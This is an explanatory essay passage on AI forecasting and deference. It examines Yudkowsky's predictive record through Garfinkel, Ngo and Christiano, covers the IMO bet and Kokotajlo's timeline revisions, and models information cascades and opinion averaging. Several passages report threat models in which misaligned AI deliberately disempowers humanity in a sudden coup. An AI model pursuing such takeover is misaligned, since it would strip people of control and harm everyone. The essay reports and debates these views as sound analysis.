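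Collecting more of the same data corrects only the regressional variant. If a forecaster was merely lucky, a new set of questions will show it. But the newcomers who learned the expert's number will still agree with him next year, and the applicants will keep writing 2032 as long as it wins grants. Someone who does well on one-year questions will probably do well on the next batch too, but that is little evidence about his forecast for 2045. To deal with these other variants, the newcomer needs a different kind of evidence, such as forecasts that people made in private or before anybody rewarded a particular answer.

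### How much evidence there is from AI

The evidence that the causal and adversarial variants affect AI forecasting is mostly anecdotal. Hassabis's admission about his urgent language is one example, and Ngo remarks that the people best at having an impact often have aims other than sounding calibrated, such as persuading others to work with them. These remarks can't show how common the problem is. Better evidence comes from other fields, including Radzevick and Moore's experiments with competing advisers.

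Even a clear pattern in AI would be hard to interpret. Suppose people who receive safety grants expect AGI much sooner than other researchers do. This would be adversarial Goodhart if applicants had adjusted their opinions to please the funder. But it could also be that the funder chose people who already agreed, or that people who study AI closely have good reasons to expect AGI soon.

Experiments could separate these explanations. A funder could ask applicants for a signed forecast and an anonymous one, and see whether the signed forecasts are closer to the funder's published view. A course could give half its students the expert's number before they make their own estimates and the other half afterwards, then score both groups on questions that resolve within a year. If the first group agreed with the expert more but scored no better, that would suggest the course was teaching students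 to agree with the expert without improving their forecasts.

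## The dispute over Eliezer Yudkowsky's track record

Many people who worry about AI got their first views on it from Eliezer Yudkowsky, and both admirers and critics have examined his past predictions to judge how far to trust him. Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher with no formal credentials in AI. In 2000 he founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), at first to build a superhuman AI. He later turned to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to develop and spread the argument that misaligned AI could wipe out humanity.

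By 2022 Yudkowsky thought this was almost certain to happen. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he and Soares published in 2025, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. He has kept campaigning since. Doom Debates' *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction, Elon's New Frenemy* (2026) discusses his $10,000 debate with an anonymous AI director and his new essay on the "irretrievability" of building superintelligence. It also links to another essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*.

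### Garfinkel's argument

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, made the best-known case against relying on Yudkowsky in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He argues that people should not defer to Yudkowsky about AI risk more than they would to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. He wrote most of the post after Yudkowsky's essay "Death with Dignity" had alarmed many readers. Garfinkel accepts that newcomers have to defer to somebody, that Yudkowsky has probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else, and that Yudkowsky's arguments deserve careful reading. He also points out that Yudkowsky doesn't ask people to defer to him and has often warned against it.

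The weight a reader gives to one extreme estimate can greatly change her conclusion. Suppose nine researchers put the risk of extinction at 5% and Yudkowsky puts it at 99%. If she weights all ten equally, the average is about 14%. If she gives Yudkowsky three times the weight of each of the others, it is about 29%. Garfinkel's estimate in 2022 was a low to middle single-digit percentage for this century. He worried that an excessive estimate would lead people to neglect other dangers, make them anxious and isolated, and give the field a reputation for irrationality.

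He cites six examples from Yudkowsky's career that he thinks show a mixed record and a tendency to state dramatic views with too much confidence.

### Nanotechnology and the institute's own AI

In an essay he last revised in 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky predicted that molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010". He noted that Eric Drexler, who had popularized the idea, gave a date of about 2013. Yudkowsky called his own date a guess, but he thought it virtually certain that people would deliberately misuse the technology, which he believed could destroy the planet. He concluded that humanity's best hope was to build a superintelligence first.

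The date was wrong, and nobody has such machines in late 2026 still. The prediction about misuse is untested because it concerned what would happen once the technology existed. Some readers thought it unfair to bring up something Yudkowsky wrote so young, and one compared it to digging up a bad high school essay. Garfinkel replied that few people that age conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade, then found an organisation and spend years trying to prevent it. He also finds the old prediction strikingly similar to Yudkowsky's current one about AI.

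In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his own small team to develop an AI that would "reach transhumanity" (surpass human abilities) between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. The institute started work on a programming language, Flare, and promised in the documentation that it would solve problems no other language realistically could. As late as 2005 he was describing a theory of AI that might let a few brilliant people finish the project.

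This prediction has clearly failed, since Yudkowsky gave a range of 15 years and the team had not built such an AI by the end of it. Garfinkel is less sure about the quality of the technical work, because he had not evaluated Flare and had only skimmed or partly read the other documents. He infers from the lack of promising later work building on them that they have aged badly.

### The debate with Hanson about sudden progress

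In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated how advanced AI would arrive. Yudkowsky said he tended to imagine "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team would combine deep new insights with published research and write an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. The AI would then improve so fast that it would soon be far more powerful than the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to depend more on computing power and accumulated knowledge.

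When Hanson raised the idea of growth by twenty orders of magnitude in a week, Yudkowsky said that this sounded right only for the end of the process, after the AI had nanotechnology. He expected the AI to reach a critical point after some years of work, then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before nanotechnology and by more after it. Garfinkel considers this view extreme even with the lower numbers, and thinks it needed much stronger support than Yudkowsky gave. Yudkowsky argued that the human genome takes up less than a gigabyte, so a mind's design can't be very complicated. He also argued that a small change in brain structure seems to separate humans, who have science, from chimpanzees, who don't. Garfinkel replies that even if a short program could match a human mind, running or training it might take enormous computing power.

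Two parts of the basement scenario look wrong in late 2026. The leading systems come from large companies, and they needed huge amounts of data and computing power. AI has also had a large commercial effect well before any takeover, with OpenAI alone earning about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025. Hanson also made mistakes, such as praising Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, which now looks like a dead end. Garfinkel adds that Yudkowsky's views were more reasonable than Hanson's in some other respects.

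It is still unclear whether progress will be sudden, but the evidence has moved towards Yudkowsky's view since Garfinkel wrote. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that progress at Anthropic is now about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. But this speedup came after years of commercial use, which is different from a program rewriting itself in a basement. If an intelligence explosion follows, Yudkowsky will have been right about its speed but wrong about who would cause it and what it would require.

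### Arguments that Yudkowsky may have overrated

Two more of Garfinkel's examples concern the strength of Yudkowsky's arguments, so no event can settle them. Yudkowsky later recalled that by the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%. Garfinkel thinks the arguments of the time had too many gaps to justify such a high figure, and that Yudkowsky's public writing made them look close to decisive. These arguments usually began with the claim that AI would improve very suddenly, giving one system the chance to take over. Many researchers later stopped finding that claim convincing.

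The forecasts of late 2026 have made it more plausible again. Garfinkel's criticism could still be right, because he later explained that it was about what people could justifiably believe before anyone had dealt with the main counterarguments. Someone who bets everything on a coin landing heads is reckless even if it does. But readers have to judge the old arguments for themselves before counting this example against Yudkowsky.

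The other example is coherence arguments, which start from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of a quantity called utility. Someone who breaks the conditions may lose out. For example, a person who prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple might pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit he started with. In a 2016 introduction to AI risk, Yudkowsky used such reasoning as a foundation for thinking about very capable AI.

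Rohin Shah objected that one can predict almost nothing about what an AI will do from coherence alone, because almost any behaviour maximises some utility function. An AI that only twitches is coherent if it values twitching. To conclude that an AI will seek power, one also has to assume something about the kind of goals it has. Garfinkel found this objection strong and noticed that people had mostly stopped using coherence arguments by 2022. In comments on his post, Shah and others showed him a more favourable reading of what Yudkowsky had meant, and Garfinkel said he might drop the example, so it is the weakest of the six.

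Finally, Garfinkel complains that Yudkowsky has never publicly taken these mistakes into account. Yudkowsky has disavowed everything he wrote before 2003, but Garfinkel thinks he did so mainly because he had been slow to see that a superhuman AI might be dangerous, and that he did not discuss why his forecasts had been so confident. Garfinkel bases this on memory and a quick rereading, and he hasn't read everything Yudkowsky has written. If Garfinkel is right, the omission matters more than any single miss from around 2000, because a forecaster who has examined why he was wrong is less likely to repeat the mistake.

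### How much six chosen examples prove

Garfinkel acknowledges that he cherry-picked the examples and that a full survey would surely give a better impression of Yudkowsky. He normally disapproves of cherry-picking, but thinks it fair when someone already has great prestige and often draws attention to his own successes. He also thinks there is about a 50% chance that he will eventually want to correct something in the post.

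The value of such a list depends on how many predictions the critic had to choose from. Suppose two forecasters both claim that 80% of their confident predictions come true. One is correct, but only 60% of the other's confident predictions come true. A critic looks for six failures in the record of one of them. If the record contains 60 independent predictions, she is almost certain to find six whichever forecaster she has picked, so readers learn almost nothing from her list. If it contains only ten, the better forecaster has a 0.6% chance of failing at least six times and the worse one has a 17% chance, so she is about 26 times as likely to find six failures if she has picked the worse one.

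Garfinkel first planned to say that his examples were the main beliefs behind Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career. That would have made the list strong evidence, because nobody has more than a handful of such beliefs. He dropped the claim because he couldn't defend it. Some years of reading old papers and mailing lists had left him thinking that Yudkowsky's record was worse than its reputation, and the examples were the ones that came to mind.

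In reflections he posted after the discussion, he conceded that he should have explained this and that the post didn't properly support its main conclusion. To say how much anyone should defer to Yudkowsky, he would have had to weigh the failures against Yudkowsky's long experience and role in developing the arguments, which he had hardly tried to do. He stood by the narrower claim that the record suggests a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, and he still thought people should discuss the records of influential thinkers in public.

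### The price of breaking new ground

Richard Ngo thought people were giving Yudkowsky's views too much weight, but he still voted against Garfinkel's post. He called Yudkowsky one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very hard topic, and said that for somebody who breaks new ground "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Critics can't write a similar post about most other people in the field because those people have never made big claims. Ngo thought this was largely because they couldn't have come up with the early insights themselves.

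A numerical example shows how strong this reply can be. Suppose a pioneer gives 60% to ten new ideas that everyone else gives 5%, and four of them turn out to be right. The pioneer was overconfident and a critic can list six failures, but his Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.28 and everyone else's is 0.36. If only one idea had been right, he would have scored 0.34 and the others 0.09. A list of failures would look damning in both cases, so it can't show whether the pioneer's forecasts were better or worse than everyone else's.

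Ngo also argued that very few people produce original ideas, and that this is easy to miss in hindsight. Once an argument is familiar, it is hard to imagine how much worse most of us would have done at inventing it, or how many foolish things we would have said along the way. In his view, if people lower their trust in anyone with visible mistakes, they will end up trusting those who speak rarely or mostly repeat the average view. Those people are themselves deferring to others, so nobody gives much weight to the few who think for themselves.

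Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident and that people should correct for it. But he thought that deference on big questions is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that exact probabilities matter less. Shah disputed this for people who have to make decisions now. Ngo gave more weight to how strongly the effective altruism community, which tries to find the best ways of doing good, had moved toward Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. That shift is good evidence in Yudkowsky's favor if members were persuaded by checking his arguments, but any part of it that came from admiration shows only that he was influential.

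Garfinkel replied that although he agreed Yudkowsky is unusually innovative, this was no reason to give his risk estimates more weight than Ngo's own. Similarly, the first person to take seriously the theory that covid leaked from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it did. Nearly everyone in the discussion already took AI risk seriously, but they still needed an accurate estimate of its probability.

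Garfinkel added that being early can even be a sign of poor calibration, because someone may reach a conclusion before everyone else by requiring less evidence for it. Pioneers may also grow attached to their theories, whereas sceptics who were later persuaded have at least shown that they can change their minds.

Both of them seem right about the merit they are defending, and Ngo doesn't recommend adopting Yudkowsky's 99% either.

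### Christiano's agreements and disagreements

Ngo told readers to look instead at a list by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI and has argued with Yudkowsky for years. Christiano (2022) begins *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* with substantial agreements. He thinks powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity, that they could arrive soon, without any warning that convinces everybody, and that a takeover might look like a sudden coup. He thinks that once AI has a large effect on the world, it will probably transform it completely within years and possibly within months, far sooner than most intellectuals expect. He also thinks that many alignment projects avoid the hardest problems, and that no existing plan is very likely to work without a lot of revision. Ngo counts it in Yudkowsky's favour that a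 leading researcher who often disagrees with him accepts all of this.

The disagreements are mostly about how the danger will develop and how sure anyone can be. Yudkowsky stresses that humanity must get alignment right on the first critical try, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. Christiano agrees, but thinks researchers can still learn a lot from experiments on weaker systems before then. He expects AI to improve itself the way people do, through research that gradually gets faster, and to help with alignment along the way. Yudkowsky compares training AI to natural selection, which favored reproductive success but gave humans other goals. Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison, because breeders can deliberately select for friendliness. He thinks this comparison leads to a much more tentative conclusion.

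Christiano repeatedly calls Yudkowsky's positions "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He cites two bad predictions as evidence about Yudkowsky's understanding of how science works. Yudkowsky bet that physicists were wrong about the Higgs boson, which they discovered in 2012, and he expected real AI to come from a small group instead of a large industry. Christiano also believes Yudkowsky would have lost many predictions to people who think more like Christiano if he had made concrete ones over the previous ten years.

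Christiano gives most of the list without arguments, and he is judging a rival. Since 2022 he has become more alarmed. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that he now predicts very rapid progress very soon, with AI possibly taking over within 6 to 12 months, and wants companies to pause. He has therefore moved much closer to Yudkowsky on timing and urgency. But he had already allowed in 2022 that the last stage might take only months, so this change doesn't mean he has accepted Yudkowsky's account of how it will happen.

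### The Olympiad forecasts

Yudkowsky and Christiano have compared their views by forecasting the same event. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms, which came from a conversation in November 2021. They asked whether, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI completed before the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, could win a gold medal there under conditions such as the normal time limits. Christiano put this at 8%. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, and after emailing him Christiano treated the figure as exactly 16%.

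Yudkowsky and Christiano staked no money. Christiano proposed to keep score in bits, where one bit means the result was twice as likely under one person's forecast as under the other's. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit. If none did, Christiano would earn log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google both announced results at the gold-medal level. The Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* shows that there was some doubt about the terms, because Yudkowsky had originally spoken of the technical ability existing by the end of 2025, while the later definition required an AI that was ready before the contest. The market settled on yes, with Christiano's confirmation, so Yudkowsky earned his bit.

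A reader who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky two thirds of the weight, if she treats the forecasts as a fair test of their judgement. Christiano first suggested doubling Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own, but then agreed that a much smaller change would be reasonable. Neither of them had thought carefully about the question. Christiano called his figure an intuition about a field he had never worked in, and said that they were both hopeful about similar methods. If the reader thinks there is only a one in four chance that the result reflects their general understanding of AI, and that it is otherwise uninformative, the ratio of Yudkowsky's weight to Christiano's falls from 2 to 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.25, which gives Yudkowsky about 56% of the total.

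Both men also thought gold unlikely. Yudkowsky's Brier score is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, both much worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. Yudkowsky did better than both groups in the persuasion tournament, although they answered later and on slightly different terms. But his 16% was not unusual. One commenter, who took his side, believed that most people working in deep learning would have given a higher figure, and another commenter gave 30%.

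A longer series of such forecasts could settle more, but it would take many questions. Suppose Yudkowsky gives 16% and Christiano 8% for each of many unrelated events, and 16% is the correct probability. Yudkowsky gains one bit of evidence in the 16% of cases where the event happens and loses about 0.13 bits in the rest, for an average gain of 0.05 bits per question. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in his favour requires 4.3 bits, which would take nearly 90 questions on average.

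Christiano and Yudkowsky found no clean disagreement that would be settled before the end of the world. Christiano wanted a claim that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that Yudkowsky would also risk a surprising prediction. Yudkowsky replied that he had already named several things that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, or somebody spending $10 trillion on training a single model. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but if Yudkowsky is right, he would be unlikely to collect his winnings before everyone is dead.

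The result is stronger evidence about AI than about either forecaster. Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a very sudden take-off from 30% to 50%.

### The best strategist, and still trusted too much

A more recent exchange on LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing, concerns his judgement about strategy. In an essay about the harm that deference does, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work for Yudkowsky's institute, called him the best strategic thinker on existential risk from AGI. Benson-Tilsen argued that people had deferred to the best strategist available and that it had still gone badly.

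Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing participant in these debates, found the praise strange. He listed several of Yudkowsky's strategic decisions that had seemed to him obvious mistakes at the time, and said he had argued against them in writing. Dai thought Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background to strategy, such as why AI might be dangerous and why people reason badly about it. He thought people had wrongly inferred from this that Yudkowsky would also be good at choosing a direction and judging whole approaches, which takes a different skill. Dai wondered why so few others had noticed the mistakes, and suggested that admiration or Yudkowsky's confident style might have kept them from doing so.

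Benson-Tilsen answered that someone can be the best and also get too much deference, and that Yudkowsky is both. He considered good explanations of the background strong evidence of strategic ability, and pointed out that they had drawn many capable people into the work. He also thought Dai underestimated how hard the questions are. Becoming an expert on even one could take a whole career, so a young person who wants to help has to defer on most of them.

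Another participant doubted that Yudkowsky's influence had been good, because one of its main effects was to draw talented young people into building AI. Benson-Tilsen asked who had predicted this in 2006 or 2010. The participant remarked that "reality doesn't grade on a curve" and pointed to a 2010 episode in which Yudkowsky's alarmed reaction to an idea he considered dangerous had only made people more fascinated by it.

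Part of the argument rested on a misunderstanding, because Dai had taken the praise as a defence of deferring to Yudkowsky. Benson-Tilsen seems right on the main point. How far to trust someone depends on how often he is right, not on how he ranks against other people. If the best strategist in a new field gets 55% of the big decisions right and the others get 50%, following him is only slightly better than following anyone else, and a community that copies him on everything will share all his mistakes. But Dai's distinction between explaining a problem and choosing what to do about it makes even Yudkowsky's ranking doubtful.

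### Kokotajlo's dated forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project, is almost as alarmed as Yudkowsky, but his record is much easier to check. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of AI progress. Admirers credit it with foreseeing much of what followed, including training runs costing $100 million and American restrictions on chip exports. But they are judging it after the fact, and it states few probabilities that can be scored.

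AI 2027, the scenario that he and his colleagues published in April 2025, contains many more numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compare its predictions for 2025 with what happened, estimating for each measure how fast progress was relative to the scenario. They estimated that overall progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised this to about 75% in July 2026 when they had more data.

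Individual predictions varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. It reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached the predicted $500 billion in October instead of June. The length of coding task that AI can complete kept up with the trajectory the forecasters say they had intended, but grew at only 66% of the pace on the graph they published, which contained an error.

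They graded themselves, and some of the results depend on their choices. For example, their February score would have been 75% instead of 65% if they had averaged over individual predictions rather than categories. But they published every quantitative prediction and its outcome in a spreadsheet, so critics can redo the calculation and see all the failures. Garfinkel's readers had no such list of Yudkowsky's predictions and their outcomes.

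Kokotajlo has also changed his forecasts in both directions. His median for AGI was about 2028 when AI 2027 came out, and he moved it later during 2025. By the end of that year he expected an "automated coder" in late 2029, meaning AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April he had moved the median for that forecast up to the middle of 2028.

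Part of that change came from new measurements, which led him to think the length of task AI can complete was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Part came from a personal judgement about how long a task an automated coder would need to complete 80% of the time. He cut this from three years to one because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model had impressed him. At one doubling every four months, the shorter requirement alone moves the date about six months earlier.

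By August the forecasters had begun to rely less on this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows what length of task would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any length would. They added forecasts based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, and ended up with slightly earlier dates. Kokotajlo then gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In November, after METR's report, he and his colleagues all moved their forecasts to 2027.

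Revising in both directions is a good sign. If a forecaster always moves his date later, readers can expect him to do so again, and would do better to use a later date than his. However, the November revision also showed that Kokotajlo's model had assigned a low probability to the speed-up he now believes in. If METR's rough estimate holds up, either something very unlikely happened or, more plausibly, the model was wrong, and the forecasters themselves are looking for the fault. Mowshowitz thinks many of the November revisions should have come months earlier, because the AI companies had already been describing how fast they were moving. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are now overreacting.

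### What records like these can show

Kokotajlo's record shows how his dates tend to err. In 2025 he expected faster progress than there was, and in 2026 progress was faster than he expected, so a reader might keep his median and widen his range. Yudkowsky's record supports a less precise correction. His early dates were far too soon, and he was wrong about how much computing power and how many people it would take to build advanced AI. Those errors are good reasons to discount his confident predictions about how or when something will happen.

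Neither record provides much evidence about whether a superintelligence would kill everyone. In 2022, Christiano said he wished Yudkowsky would at least make more predictions that people could check in the meantime.

Yudkowsky argues in his defence that an outcome can be much easier to predict than the path to it. Anyone can be sure that a chess champion will beat a beginner without being able to predict a single move. If that comparison fits superintelligence, neither his failed predictions about dates, teams and computing power nor his successful ones, including the Olympiad forecast, are much evidence about whether his conclusion is right. A reader has to decide from his arguments whether humanity is in the beginner's position.

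## How a deference cascade works

In a deference cascade, people adopt a view from others who also adopted it secondhand, so its apparent support outgrows the evidence for it. For example, a reader who adopts a forecaster's view without checking his arguments may pass it on, and the people who hear it from her may count her as one more informed supporter. This can happen even if everyone is honest and intelligent. Economists have a precise model of an especially strict version, the information cascade, in which each person rationally copies earlier choices and so adds no new information.

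### Copying in a queue

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) illustrates the idea with a paper that two journals have rejected. A referee at a third journal who hears about the rejections has some reason to reject it too, because he can't judge its quality perfectly. A good paper may therefore never be published. The economist Abhijit Banerjee independently developed a similar model at about the same time.

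Suppose the members of a community decide one after another whether to plan for AGI within ten years. At first, planning for it seems equally likely to be right or wrong. Each member has private evidence, which points to the right choice 70% of the time. Each can see what earlier members chose, but not their reasons.

1. The first person follows her own evidence.
2. The second person can tell from her choice what her evidence was. If his own evidence agrees, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin.
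3. If the first two people chose differently, the third learns nothing from them and follows her own evidence. If they made the same choice, she copies it, whatever her own evidence.
4. The fourth person knows that the third would have copied the first two in any case, so her choice tells him nothing. He is in the same position as she was, so he copies too, as does everyone after him.

The third person should copy the first two even if her own evidence favours the other option. If planning for AGI is right, the first two people both choose it with a probability of 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2), or 59.5%. If it is wrong, they both choose it with a probability of 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2), or 19.5%. Two matching choices are therefore about 3.05 times as likely when they are right as when they are wrong. Her own evidence favours the other option by only 0.7/0.3, or 2.33 to 1. Dividing 3.05 by 2.33 gives odds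 of 1.31 to 1 that the first two are right, which is a probability of 57%.

With the same figures, the first two people start a correct cascade 59.5% of the time and a wrong one 19.5% of the time. In the other 21% of cases they disagree, and the process starts again with the next two. Wrong cascades therefore make up 0.195/(0.595 + 0.195), or 24.7%, of cascades. After ten people, the chance that no cascade has formed is only 0.04%. People who join after a cascade has formed add no information, so a group of a million is just as likely to be wrong as a group of twenty.

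A person who ignored everyone else would be wrong 30% of the time, so the whole queue does only slightly better than one member alone. If 101 people chose privately and then voted, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 votes.

The share of groups that go wrong depends on the assumptions. It is 15.5% if undecided people always follow their own evidence instead of tossing a coin. With the coin toss, it is 37% if each person's evidence is right 60% of the time, and 6% if it is right 90% of the time. In each case, adding more people to a long queue hardly changes the share.

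In the model, people also get their evidence without effort. If getting it took a month of reading, nobody in a cascade would have a reason to do it, because the evidence couldn't change their choice.

### A leader who speaks first

Now suppose a well-known forecaster chooses first, and everyone believes he is right 80% of the time. His choice favours one option by 4 to 1. The second person's evidence can favour the other by only 2.33 to 1, so she follows him whatever she has read. The third person knows this, learns nothing from her choice and follows him too, so the cascade now starts after a single choice.

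If the leader is in fact right only 60% of the time, so is the whole group. Any other member would have done better alone, at 70%, and the group would have been right 75% of the time if it had started without him. Everyone has reasoned correctly from one false belief about the leader's accuracy. They can't discover the mistake by watching each other, because their choices no longer reflect their own evidence. A lucky success or a confident manner can easily make a forecaster seem 20 percentage points more accurate than he is.

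A leader can do harm even if people judge his accuracy correctly. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that everyone after the second person is better off if the leader is slightly less accurate than they are, instead of slightly more. If the others would each be right 70% of the time on their own and the leader 71%, everyone follows him and the group is right 71% of the time. If he is right 69% of the time, the second person trusts her own evidence more than his, so the others can learn from her choice. When many people choose in turn, they then settle on the right answer about 80% of the time.

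It would therefore be best if the least informed people chose first. But Bikhchandani and colleagues find it hard to imagine that order arising on its own. They expect the best-informed person to choose first when people can wait, since that person has least to gain by waiting to see what others do.

The leader may owe his own position to a cascade. Suppose newcomers choose in turn which of two forecasters to follow, and each has private evidence that identifies the better one 70% of the time. If they can see earlier choices, about a quarter of such communities will settle on the worse forecaster, by the same calculation as before. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen listed dangers of deference in 2022 and warned that all of them get worse when people choose whom to defer to by how much others already defer to that person.

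### Why cascades break easily

An information cascade contains only the evidence of the first one or two people, however many join it. The person who copied the first two despite her own contrary evidence was only 57% sure that they were right. If someone then publishes evidence against them that is right slightly more than 57% of the time, she will follow her own evidence instead, and later people can learn from her choice again. The published evidence is weaker than any single member's own, yet it would have the same effect after a million people had joined. Breaking the cascade behind the leader takes stronger evidence that is right more than 63% of the time, because people believe he is right 80% of the time.

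A well-informed latecomer can also break a cascade. Someone whose own evidence is right more than about 75% of the time should follow that evidence even when it contradicts the first two people and everyone who copied them.

Regular public evidence makes a large difference in the long run. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that if private evidence is right 75% of the time and there is no public evidence, 81% of groups end up in the right cascade. If the public also receives an average of one piece of evidence of the same quality for every thousand people, the share rises to 86%, and with ten pieces it rises to 98%. But weak public evidence released before anyone has chosen can leave some people worse off, because the first person's choice may then reveal less about her own evidence.

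They also describe a possible real cascade. Between 1945 and 1947, the share of 84 growers in a New Mexico village who planted a new hybrid corn rose from nothing to 60%, because it yielded three times as much as the old seed. Two years later the share was down to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse. This shows how fast a shared practice can collapse, but the growers may each have given up the corn because they disliked its taste, without copying their neighbours.

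Cascades may be harder to break in practice than in the model, where people know how little evidence the crowd's choice reflects. Someone who counts every imitator as an independent supporter will hardly react to one new piece of contrary evidence.

### Exact credences prevent a strict cascade

The queue loses information because people can only choose yes or no. Suppose instead that each person states an exact credence. If the first person's evidence favours AGI within ten years, she says 70%. The second says 84% if his evidence agrees with hers and 50% if it doesn't, so everyone can infer his evidence. If he says 84% and the third person has contrary evidence, she says 70% instead of copying him. The hundredth person can use the evidence of all ninety-nine people before her.

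Stating exact credences also limits the damage from an overrated leader. If he says 80%, someone with contrary evidence might say 63%, and the next person can see that she disagreed. The group still gives his view too much weight, but counts it only once, and the evidence of enough other people will outweigh it.

Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a proof by Lee that behaviour generally converges on the right action when people can choose from a continuous range. Banerjee's model also has a continuous range of options, but only the exactly right one brings any reward, so people gain nothing by moving slightly away from the crowd and can still cascade to a wrong option.

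This seriously limits how far the strict model applies to AI forecasts. Two researchers who exchange probabilities for each date, or who explain their reasons, can learn from each other in a way that the people in the queue can't. But the decisions people base on those forecasts are often coarse. A student either leaves university or stays, and onlookers who see her leave can't tell whether she gave AGI by 2030 a 55% chance or a 95% chance. People also leave out detail when they repeat someone's probabilities, for example by saying only that the person has "short timelines".

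Even if people share their exact credences, they can pool their evidence only if everyone knows who spoke before whom and can work out what each person added. Nobody can do this in a community where hundreds of people talk, read and listen to podcasts at the same time.

### Repeated averaging

Morris DeGroot's model, from 1974, assumes that people do something much simpler. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own opinion and those of the people they listen to. If Tᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j, with each person's weights adding up to 1, the rule is:

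new opinion of i = Tᵢ₁ × opinion of 1 + Tᵢ₂ × opinion of 2 + … + Tᵢₙ × opinion of n

People keep giving each other's opinions the same weights and don't adjust for hearing the same information twice. They all end up with the same opinion as long as everyone is connected, at least indirectly, and opinions don't keep swapping back and forth. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, ask when that opinion will be accurate.

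Suppose a leader gives 90% of the weight to his own opinion and 10% to his followers' opinions. Each follower gives half of the weight to the leader's opinion and divides the other half among the followers' opinions, including her own. The leader starts with a 90% credence in AGI by 2035, and the followers start with an average of 30%.

| Round | Leader | Followers' average |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 30% |
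| 1 | 84% | 60% |
| 2 | 81.6% | 72% |
| 3 | 80.6% | 76.8% |
| In the end | 80% | 80% |

The leader gives up ten percentage points and the followers move by fifty. The final opinion is a weighted average of the opinions people started with, and each person's weight in it is their influence. Someone's influence is the weight that each person gives them, multiplied by that person's own influence and added up over everyone. If the leader's influence is s, the followers together have 1 − s, so:

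s = 0.9s + 0.5(1 − s)

The solution is s = 5/6. All the followers together have the remaining sixth, whether there are ten of them or ten million.

This makes the final opinion little better than the leader's first guess. If everyone's first opinion has an error of the same typical size, unrelated to the others' errors, the final error of a very large community is still five sixths of that size. A hundred people who gave everyone equal weight would reduce the error to a tenth of its original size.

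More generally, if followers give the leader a weight of a and he gives them a weight of b, his share of the influence is a/(a + b). A leader can therefore gain influence by being stubborn as well as popular. If followers gave him only 5% of the weight and he still gave them 10%, he would have a third of the influence. If he never listened to anyone, everyone would eventually adopt his opinion exactly, even if they gave him only 1% of the weight each time.

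Golub and Jackson prove that a growing society converges on the truth only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero. They assume that people's first opinions are independent and right on average, so their result doesn't cover errors that everybody shares.

A leader can break this condition even without devoted followers. Suppose each ordinary member of a community listens to ten other ordinary members and one famous forecaster, all of whom listen back, and everyone divides their attention equally among the people they listen to. Influence is then proportional to a person's number of connections, so the forecaster has a twelfth of the total however large the community becomes.

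A deference cascade also arises if everyone listens to the same small group, even indirectly. A newcomer who has never read a particular forecaster may listen only to people who have. How quickly people agree is unrelated to whether they are right, so a community's quick agreement on a date for AGI is no reason to trust that date.

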